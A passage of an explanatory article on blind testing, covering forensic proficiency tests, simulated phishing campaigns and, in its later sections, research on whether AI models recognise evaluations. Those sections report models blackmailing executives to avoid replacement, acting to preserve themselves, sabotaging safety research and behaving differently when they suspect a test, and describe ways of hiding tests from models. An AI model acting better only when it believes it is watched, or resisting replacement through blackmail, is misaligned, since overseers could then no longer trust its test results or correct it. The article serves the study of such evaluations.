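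Courts have used laboratories' proficiency test results. Peterson and Gaensslen describe a 1989 case in which the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected DNA evidence, partly because the laboratory had made errors in an early proficiency test. They also note that a reference manual for federal judges suggests giving more weight to results from blind tests than to results from open ones.

One way to express the weight of an identification is to divide the probability that the laboratory reports one when the same gun fired both items by the probability that it reports one when different guns did. In Houston, examiners reported an identification in 69% of same-gun comparisons and 0% of different-gun comparisons. Dividing 69% by zero would make the evidence infinitely strong, which no number of tests could justify.

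If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. For the 143 different-gun comparisons, the limit is 3/143, or 2.1%, so an identification would be at least about 33 times (0.69/0.021) as likely when the guns are the same as when they are different. Excluding inconclusive answers leaves only 37 comparisons and raises the upper limit to 8%. Even these limits are somewhat too low, because comparisons within a case often involve the same items and examiners and so aren't independent.

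Showing that false identifications happen less than once in 1,000 comparisons would take about 3,000 different-gun comparisons without an error. At Houston's pace of 26 a year, that would take more than a century. A smaller laboratory that completed 200 firearms cases a year and followed the 5% target would need even longer, because it would have only ten blind cases a year. Several laboratories could pool their results, but a court would then have their average error rate, which might be lower than that of the laboratory whose evidence it was considering. The Houston centre hopes that other laboratories will examine test items fired from the same guns, so that they can compare their blind results.

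A laboratory that makes its own test cases can afford the supplies. In 2018 Houston spent about $30,000 on materials for blind tests, nearly all of it for toxicology, and $28,000 on commercial open tests. Staff time is a greater obstacle. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time people, which a laboratory with a dozen staff could hardly spare.

An error rate also applies only to cases like those in the test. Houston deliberately chooses difficult gun comparisons, so its share of inconclusive answers may be higher than in live work. Its single-person DNA samples are easier than many real ones. Commercial tests often differ from real cases too. *Interpol review of fingermark composition and visualization 2022-2025* (2026) describes a European project that bought and tried several fingerprint tests. The project judged the market good overall but found that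 the tests' difficulty didn't reflect the complexity of real cases.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) compares proficiency tests to checking an instrument's calibration, where failing undermines any claim to accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field. A defence lawyer could therefore use a failed blind test to challenge the evidence, while a prosecutor citing a laboratory's perfect record would still have to show that the test cases were as hard as the one before the court.

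## Fake phishing emails sent to employees

Phishing is the use of emails to trick people into opening a harmful file, visiting a fake website or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to find out who falls for them. A large employer can send a blind case to thousands of people in a day, whereas the Houston laboratory completed about 900 blind samples in three years.

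Employers use these emails to train employees as well as test them. An employee who clicks is usually taken straight to a page that explains the mistake. Until then the email seemed real, and advocates expect people to remember advice better when it follows an actual error.

### How a campaign works

Security staff, often helped by a specialist company, first choose a lure, the story that gives people a reason to click. It might be a parcel delivery, a shared document or a password problem. The link leads to a website that the testers control, so they can record who clicked. In some campaigns the website also asks for a password. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) counted anyone who submitted one as having fallen for the email. The passwords were not checked, so the count may include people who saw through the trick and typed nonsense.

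Employers usually report a click rate and a reporting rate. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) defines these as the share of people sent the email who clicked and the share who alerted their organisation. Most people do neither. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university and found a click rate of 12.5% and a reporting rate of 5.6%. In the campaigns that tracked whether people opened the email, only 35% did, so many employees who passed by not clicking had made no decision about it.

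Software can also distort the click rate. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large health system. Its security team had to set the email system to let the fake messages through. When a setting was wrong, the system quarantined nearly all the emails for some employees, and in two early months Microsoft's scanner followed some of the links. The researchers removed the scanner's clicks, but an employer that didn't notice them would have attributed them to its staff.

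Employers want employees to recognise fake phishing emails, whereas a doctor who recognises an actor may spoil the test. The fakes still need a good disguise, because people may learn to spot them without getting better at spotting a criminal's emails. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, some employees saw a warning above each simulated email, but the company did not add these warnings to suspicious real emails. Those employees clicked about a third as often as employees who saw no warning. As the researchers acknowledge, some may have learned that the warning meant an exercise. An employee who reports an email may suspect either a criminal or the security department, so the reporting rate can't be used to measure how often employees recognise a test.

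### Training at the moment of failure

Lain and colleagues worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. These employees knew that the company ran such exercises but not that they were in a study. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. The page explained the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, both optional.

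Each half of the employees received about 59,000 emails. Those assigned to training clicked 3,593 times (6.1%) and the others 3,087 times (5.2%). The training could only affect people who had already fallen for an email, and the difference was clearest among repeat clickers. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire and only some of them remembered the page.

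Ho and colleagues found that training helped slightly. The health system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them monthly simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Control group members who clicked saw an error message that didn't mention phishing. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. Averaged over the ten lures, the click rate was about 12% in the trained groups and nearly 14% in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The two groups with static pages also had lower click rates than the control group, so a static format alone can't explain why training seemed to backfire in the earlier study.

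More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. Volunteers know that the training is the point of the study, while an employee who clicks on a fake invoice was trying to do something else. This may be why laboratory studies have generally reported better results from training.

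Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw interactive training but never finished it. They may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because employees who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, while finishing a static page took only a button click, so completing the interactive kind may be a better sign that someone is careful. Only a study that got a randomly chosen group of employees to finish the training could settle this.

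Training before the test hasn't done much better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, gave employees of an American financial technology firm either a lecture with a quiz or the same lecture with interactive exercises. Each of the 12,511 participants later received one simulated email. Neither kind of training significantly changed the click rate, but the untrained group had only 462 people. With about 10% clicking, the margin of error on that group's rate is nearly three percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

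Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training slightly reduced clicks, but no more than an email warning employees about the consequences of failing another test did. The training pages may therefore work only as reminders, in which case an employer could get the same benefit without writing any lessons.

### How easier emails lower the click rate

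A click rate depends on the email as well as on the people who receive it. The table shows some of the results from San Diego. The last column is the average for the four trained groups.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
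| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

A hypothetical company gives its 1,000 employees no phishing training, and they respond to each lure just as the control group did. In spring it sends the email about vacation policy, and 310 people click. In autumn it sends the one about benefits, and 90 click. The click rate falls by 71% only because the email is different, but a security manager might conclude that employees have become better at spotting phishing.

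Suppose the company trains its staff and gets the results in the last column. The number of clicks falls from 308 to 68, a drop of 24 percentage points. Twenty-two of those points would have come from the change of email alone. To detect the other two, the company needs a group of untrained employees who receive the same emails. It could also send the emails in a different random order to each employee, as Lain and colleagues did with their first six emails, so that the easy ones don't all come at the end.

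In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed rating how hard each email is to detect. NIST had click data from its own staff at work. NIST's *The Phish Scale* warns that a low click rate can create a false sense of security if the emails were too easy to detect or resembled an earlier exercise.

A rater first counts the cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or a link whose text hides its true address. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. There are five elements, each scored with an even number from 0 to 8:

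premise alignment = (workplace process + workplace relevance + fit with other events + worry about not clicking) − earlier training

A premise alignment score of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. Suppose an email about vacation policy scores 6, 8, 4 and 4 on the first four elements and 2 for earlier training. Its premise alignment is 22 minus 2, or 20, which is strong. If the email has ten cues, the guide rates it as very difficult to detect.

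The last element makes it harder to measure the effect of training. If the company then warns everybody about fake vacation policies, the training score might rise from 2 to 8. That would lower the premise alignment to 14, and the same email would be rated only moderately difficult. A company that compared only emails with the same rating could therefore miss some of the improvement. It would do better to keep the training score fixed when comparing results over time.

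Rozema and Davis used the scale to rate 19 emails and found that 7.0% of people clicked on the easy ones and 15.0% on the hard ones. The scale therefore captures a real difference, but probably not all of it. In San Diego, the most effective lure got 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the least effective. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the San Diego researchers didn't use the scale and averaging the emails within the easy and hard categories narrows the range. Still, two emails with the same rating could have quite different click rates, so treating them as interchangeable would be unwise.

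### From simulated emails to real attacks

At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who clicked on one simulated phishing email had a 20.0% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking and then being sent to a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They can't separate the two effects because everyone who clicked was sent to the page.

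Four out of five people who clicked on one email did not click on the next, so a single click is weak evidence about an individual. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.11 between clicking on one email and clicking on the next. An employer would need to send each person roughly 19 emails to reach a reliability of 0.7, by the formula used earlier for projected weapons. The university sent 17 in almost four years. Reporting was much more consistent than clicking. Of those who reported one email, 43% reported the next, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

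Even a consistent score might not predict how someone handles a real attack, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Neither Lain and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues had a record of who clicked on real phishing emails. Such a record would be hard to compile because an employer may not learn about a real click unless the employee reports it or the attack causes visible damage. When employees in the study by Lain and colleagues fell for a simulated email and saw no training page, only 6% immediately reported it. If people behave the same way after real attacks, a list of known victims would omit most of the people who clicked.

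Employees report both real and simulated attacks. In the last five months of their study, Lain and colleagues recorded 918 reports of real phishing emails, which led them to 252 campaigns with a total of 28,830 messages. The reports amount to about 3% of those messages, whereas employees reported 9% of the simulated emails. This comparison doesn't show whether people are better at spotting simulated emails, because only about 21,000 of the company's employees had the reporting button and many of the real messages may have gone to people without it.

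Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But the study covered security training in general, and organisations that take training seriously may also have better technical defences. An employer can't conclude from it whether halving the click rate on simulated emails would halve the number of successful attacks.

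### The fake holiday bonus

In December 2020, employees of the internet company GoDaddy received an email offering a $650 holiday bonus in place of the annual party, which the company could not hold that year. According to the Copper Courier, the email came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain and asked employees to fill in their details by 18 December. About 500 people did. Two days later, the company told them they had failed a phishing test, and there was no bonus. Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus* reported that they also had to take security training, and that some people on Twitter threatened to move their websites to other companies.

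The objection is that the employer exploited its employees' hopes in a hard year and then treated them as careless for believing the email. They may trust its next message less, including a genuine one about pay. GoDaddy apologised, but also said in a statement carried by NDTV that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today". Criminals do promise money, and they don't avoid a subject because it is unkind. An employer that leaves out such lures won't find out how its staff respond to them.

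This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the whole test. An employee who checked the sender's address would have found the company's own domain, which is normally a reason to trust an email. An attacker can sometimes forge such an address or break into a real account, but preventing this is mainly the job of the company's technical staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy’s Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* similarly argues that ordinary employees shouldn't have to carry the burden of every threat. A test can also be convincing without a cruel lure. In San Diego, nearly a third of recipients clicked on an email about vacation policy.

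Research on how employees feel about these tests is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the chance to practise, though people who agree to be interviewed may be more favourable than their colleagues. They also cite studies that found stress and fatigue. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites earlier research in which threatening people with consequences did more harm than good. UC San Diego Health told its staff that their results would not affect their jobs, which removes one reason for resentment, but it gave no debriefing beyond the training page.

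A lure can also disrupt work. The company that Lain and colleagues studied had planned a ninth email, imitating a fraud in which a criminal poses as the chief executive. The testers cancelled it because it caused so much confusion inside the company.

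## Whether AI models can tell a test from real use

A language model works from text: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the output of any software it operates. To hide a test from the model, a tester has to make that text look real. The tester doesn't have to imitate an accent or body language, but the model can take every word into account, and its training data may have included the test itself.

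### What gives a test away

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) sorts the clues that models mention into four groups. The first is format, such as multiple-choice answers or stiff, formal questions. The second is details that look invented, such as a mock website or code with oversimplified names. Third, a model may remember a well-known benchmark from its training data. Fourth, it may infer from the context that somebody wants to find out what it will do.

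Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used these groups to study six small models. They asked each model whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), format and invented details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion, these surface clues still made up about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved a remembered benchmark or the purpose of the prompt. However, one of the two sets of prompts consisted of school maths problems and real chats, which made format an easy clue. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

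Removing the surface clues helps only partly. Singh and Chaudhary had another AI model rewrite 200 prompts that the small models had confidently classified as tests. The small models then classified the rewritten prompts as real use in 48% of cases on average.

Models can also interpret the same clue differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this line as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task to be practical work, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too.

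In longer tests, the simulated surroundings can look unrealistic. Many testers use Petri, an open-source program from the AI company Anthropic, in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the computer's responses for the model being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that Petri sometimes supplied suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. Real computers produce more clutter, and in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Achu Menon describes instructing Petri to add warnings about disk space and outdated software, and to give the simulated user casual language and an occasional typo. The Houston laboratory's testers had started writing messily for the same reason.

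### Different kinds of evaluation awareness

A doctor who suspects that a patient is an actor may say so during the visit, admit it only when researchers ask, or never mention it. Similarly, a model may recognise a test when asked, or it may raise the possibility unprompted, which is called verbalised evaluation awareness. Its internal calculations may also differ between tests and real use even when nothing it writes shows this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model either has or lacks.

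Each kind of test awareness needs its own measurement. Researchers can ask a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, search its answers and reasoning for mentions of a test, or examine its internal computations.

### Asking models to classify transcripts

Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues report that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each one as an evaluation or real use.

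The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score for looking like a test than a randomly chosen real transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Three tests score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real conversations score 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Pairing each test with each real conversation gives nine pairs. The test scores higher in seven pairs, the same in one and lower in one. The tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

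If a transcript counts as a test when at least three of the model's five answers are "test", the model has a recognition rate of 67% and a false suspicion rate of 33%. With questions that are more leading, the model might give one more "test" answer for every transcript. The recognition rate would rise to 100% and the false suspicion rate to 67%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order of the scores would not change. The AUROC is therefore useful for comparing models that differ in how readily they call something a test.

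The best model that Needham and colleagues tested had an overall AUROC of 0.83 at telling tests from real use. The figure reached 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses software to carry out a task in several steps. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability*.

Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and 12 models as judges. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then to 0.83. Anthropic's rose more, but part of that may be due to model size, because Haiku is its small model. The most recent judges date from March 2026, so later models may do better.

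The share of tests a model recognises depends on how readily it calls something a test, as well as on its AUROC. We can estimate this share roughly by assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the mammogram example. An AUROC of 0.76 then corresponds to a d′ of 1.0, and 0.89 to a d′ of about 1.7. A model that mistook 5% of real conversations for tests would recognise about 26% of tests at the lower AUROC and 54% at the higher one.

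According to the mixture formula, a high pass rate is still informative when a model recognises about half the tests, as long as it recognises no more of them while working than when someone asks whether they are tests.

### How transcripts and questions change the score

Li and colleagues found that a judge's scores for how test-like a real conversation looks depend partly on which AI model took part in it. They collected real coding sessions with six models and had each model judge about 50 sessions from each of the six. Although all the sessions were real, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

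The difference between models could have arisen because people bring them different tasks. To check this, the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and the reply, then had the judge replace the reply with its own. The share of variance due to the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, and requests to Opus 4.5 now looked the most test-like. The difference therefore came mainly from the models' writing style.

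This can distort comparisons between studies. If one study takes its real conversations mostly from Claude and another mostly from GPT, the first may find that tests are easier to recognise, even with the same tests and the same judge. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the judge's own family. When there are too few of these, they offer a statistical correction, which raised the AUROC of six leading judges by 0.03 to 0.07. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include this correction.

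The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. For the same transcripts of software-repair tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure its performance, but it nearly always answered that they came from a benchmark. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for one model and used them for all. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five of 20 questions for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination. Of six leading judges, three gained nothing from this tailoring and the others gained up to 0.08. The gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models was only 0.05, so a fixed set of questions could easily rank models in the wrong order.

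A model can also score well by recognising the format of test questions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. They then tried a set of prompts in which some from real use looked like benchmark questions and some from tests looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format a test. The best model on these prompts still reached 0.622, so not every model was reduced to guessing, and models as capable as Opus 4.6 may depend less on format.

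Li and colleagues regard their method as giving an upper limit on evaluation awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The judge also reads the whole transcript, whereas a model taking the test must start acting before it has seen the rest. But the limit holds only if the judge answers honestly. Asking whether a transcript is a test may also make an ambiguous real conversation look more like one, without changing how an obvious test looks. The AUROC can't correct for an effect that differs between transcripts.

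### Suspicions that a model mentions

Searching a model's output for mentions of a test avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models work as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. They used an AI model to scan the answers and reasoning for mentions of a possible test, and people checked the passages it flagged. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it could reason first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

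These figures are lower limits on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't see its reasoning, and the model wrote little while using tools. A model may also begin to mention tests less often without recognising fewer of them. In a comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 but recognised them much more often when asked.

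A model's mention of a possible test is also limited evidence that it believes it is being tested. Souly and colleagues counted any such mention, however uncertain, and report that models often raised the idea and then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Their figures may therefore include many cases in which a model considered the possibility of a test and dismissed it.

Petri also makes counting harder because it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach when a model voices suspicion. Counting only the final version would miss the suspicion that caused the restart. If suspicion in any version counted as recognising the test, conversations with many restarts would be more likely to be counted. The 12.7% and the other figures are averages over all the versions.

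How often a model mentions testing during tests is hard to interpret without knowing how often it does so in real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam, the first open model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection used another AI model to look for mentions of testing in Beam's responses to safety tests and to prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Mentions were about as common in the safety tests as with the real prompts, except in tests that tried to trick Beam into breaking its rules. Reflection adds that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so although the comparison can expose an unrealistic test, it can't prove that a test is convincing.

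### Signals inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that detects a pattern in these numbers, to distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made one from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested real use, with words such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other a test, with words such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

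For each pair i, they recorded the activations at the last piece of text in both prompts and subtracted one list from the other. They then averaged the n = 16 differences:

v = (1/n) · Σ (a(real prompt i) − a(test prompt i))

Here a stands for the activations in one layer. The average, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations that points from "test" towards "real use". To score a new prompt x, they measured how far its activations lie in that direction:

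score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

A low score means the prompt looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues tried the probes on real WildChat prompts and on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. In all six open models they studied, at least one layer separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7. Some layers did no better than chance, so choosing the best layer afterwards slightly overstates how well the probes work. A probe can also respond to any difference between the two sets of prompts, including format, so a high AUROC doesn't prove that the model represents the idea of being tested.

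The probes' scores hardly matched what the models wrote. On 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The correlation between the probe's score and the amount of awareness in the response was never stronger than 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the amount of awareness was zero in nearly every response and so varied little. But when the researchers pushed activations along the probe's direction towards "test", three of the four models they tried this on mentioned testing more often, so the direction does have some connection with what models write.

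Nayan and colleagues also rewrote prompts until models could no longer classify them better than chance, but probes still separated test prompts from real-use prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. Across models, only one of 15 correlations between results from their different experiments was statistically significant, so a tester can't use a low result on one measure to predict a low result on another.

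The measured effect of model size also depends on the method. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports probe results that improve steadily as models grow from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. But the main analysis excluded the Qwen family, whose results did not improve with size, so the claimed law is weaker than the title suggests. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17.

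Probes don't rely on the model to answer a question honestly or to mention that it may be in a test. But they require access to the model's internal numbers, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### The realism win rate

Testers often compare ways of disguising a test by their realism win rate. They show a judge one synthetic transcript and one real one, ask which is more realistic, and count how often the judge picks the synthetic one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

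Menon tested this measure with ten synthetic transcripts and ten real conversations from WildChat. Half the synthetic ones gave an AI model the chance to stop its own shutdown, and the others gave it the chance to tamper with a system that monitored it. Menon showed the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, every pair in both orders. They were more likely to pick the synthetic transcript when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet and 7 to 9 for Opus. Sonnet described one transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

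Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of coming second, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. After averaging, Sonnet picked the synthetic transcript in 28% to 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario, and Opus in 4.4% to 7%. Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. Every real conversation got a higher average rating than every synthetic one, which implies a win rate of 0%. A tester who used only Sonnet's win rate could conclude that the synthetic transcripts were almost indistinguishable from real ones, although Sonnet could identify them when it rated each transcript separately.

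Some of the gap may come from averaging. Each separate rating was the mean of three attempts, which evens out random errors, while each paired comparison counted individually. But random errors are unlikely to explain a rate of 45% if the judge can reliably detect the difference. Separate ratings are also closer to what a model faces when taking a test, because it has no real conversation to compare with the test. The study was small and used two judges from one company, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

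### Simulated and real coding sessions

Souly and colleagues compared simulated sessions with real ones in which their institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A model might recognise a simulation because the surroundings look fake or the task is unusual. To separate these causes, the researchers had an AI model summarise the task in each real session, then ran the same tasks in their simulator. The simulator was a version of Petri that they had improved by studying the tools and messages Claude Code really uses.

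When models saw one real and one simulated session with ordinary tasks, most did worse than chance at picking the simulation. The best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. For a choice between two sessions, this is comparable to an AUROC of 0.62, well below the figures for the public benchmarks. When the institute showed the models one session at a time, they labeled real sessions as tests about as often as simulated ones.

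Menon's results are a reason for some caution about the 62%. The institute put the pairs in random order, but a judge swayed by order will still make mistakes that pull its accuracy towards 50%. Order is unlikely to explain everything, because the single-session results agree with the paired ones. Writing style is another complication, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the replies in its own simulated ones.

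The sabotage scenarios were less convincing. Even with the improved simulator, all the models tested judged them more test-like than the real sessions, and their explanations often cited the more sensitive situations and higher stakes. The improvements still helped, since Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved simulator's version less test-like than original Petri's 74% of the time.

### Tests of rare situations

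In some of the institute's scenarios, the assistant has to help make an AI model that shares its name less inclined to preserve itself. Coding assistants seldom get such requests in live work. Suppose this request comes up in 1,000 tests for every real case. Even if the test and real versions were identical word for word, a model that knew this ratio would be right to put the chance of a test at 99.9%. Making the files and users more realistic could not lower that probability any further.

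This kind of certainty does little harm in a test of an airport screener, because the score depends only on whether the screener notices the gun. But the institute wants to know what the model does after it notices its situation, and a model that suspects a test may act differently.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, but that a test can still be informative if the task would cause the same suspicion in real use. For such tasks, the recognition rate and the false suspicion rate would be equal, and the model would have no basis for treating the test differently. This was hard to check because the institute, though it had plenty of real sessions with ordinary tasks, had no real sabotage cases to compare with its simulated ones. A model might notice that a simulated case lacks some detail that the testers didn't know to include. If AI companies give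 models this kind of research work, their records could provide the missing comparison, and the task itself would become less of a clue that the model is being tested.

Until then, testers can choose more ordinary tasks. The institute's models mentioned testing less often when the research had a routine aim, such as improving a model's maths, than when it concerned safety. But a model that works honestly on maths might still sabotage research meant to change its values, and the institute designed the scenarios to find out whether it would.

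## How AI models behave when they think they are being tested

Recognising a test does not spoil the result if the model behaves as it would have anyway. The easiest way to look for a difference is to run the same scenario many times and compare the runs the model believes are real with those it believes are tests. Researchers get better evidence that this belief causes the difference by changing what the model believes, although doing so can easily affect other things too.

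### Blackmail in runs that Claude called real

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put language models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and gave it an opportunity for blackmail. To get most models to resort to blackmail, the researchers had to make the chief executive unreachable, have employees try and fail to change the technology chief's mind, and set an imminent deadline. They also asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real. According to an account quoted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was an evaluation.

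Those rates give an odds ratio of about 18, compared with about 3 for hospital staff washing their hands under open and secret observation. But the hospital researchers decided when staff could see an observer, whereas Claude's runs were grouped by whether Claude itself thought it was being tested.

A gap this large can appear even if the model's conclusion about whether the scenario is real has no effect on its conduct. Suppose that in half the runs Claude happens to reason cautiously, never blackmails anyone, and concludes 90% of the time that the scenario is a test. In the other half, it reasons less cautiously, blackmails someone 61% of the time, and concludes only 10% of the time that the scenario is a test. The blackmail rate would be 54.9% in the runs it called real and 6.1% in the runs it called tests, which is almost what the researchers found. The model's conduct could also affect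 its conclusion, because a model that is already refusing may call the scenario a test to explain the refusal.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, reports that two outside organisations found a similar association in an early version of the model. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. However, the new model referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some tasks, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of a test. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the low deception rate.

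The AI Security Institute tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it learned that it would be replaced. It acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1, but it also mentioned being in a test far more often than either. Because the three models were trained differently, Sonnet 4.5 could have become better behaved and more suspicious of tests for separate reasons.

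### Suppressing the signal inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

To look for a causal effect, Anthropic changed the model's activations while the model was running. It first had to find activations that might represent the idea of a test, so it trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. It then compared the features in an early version of the model and the final one on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct. Several features for fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most. On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the scenario text, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about a test.

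The researchers chose ten features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They added four directions made from pairs of prompts, the same way Heidari and colleagues made their probe. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They pushed the model's activations away from one of these 14 directions throughout each scenario and recorded what the model did.

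| Test | Mentioned a test, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct, signal suppressed | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

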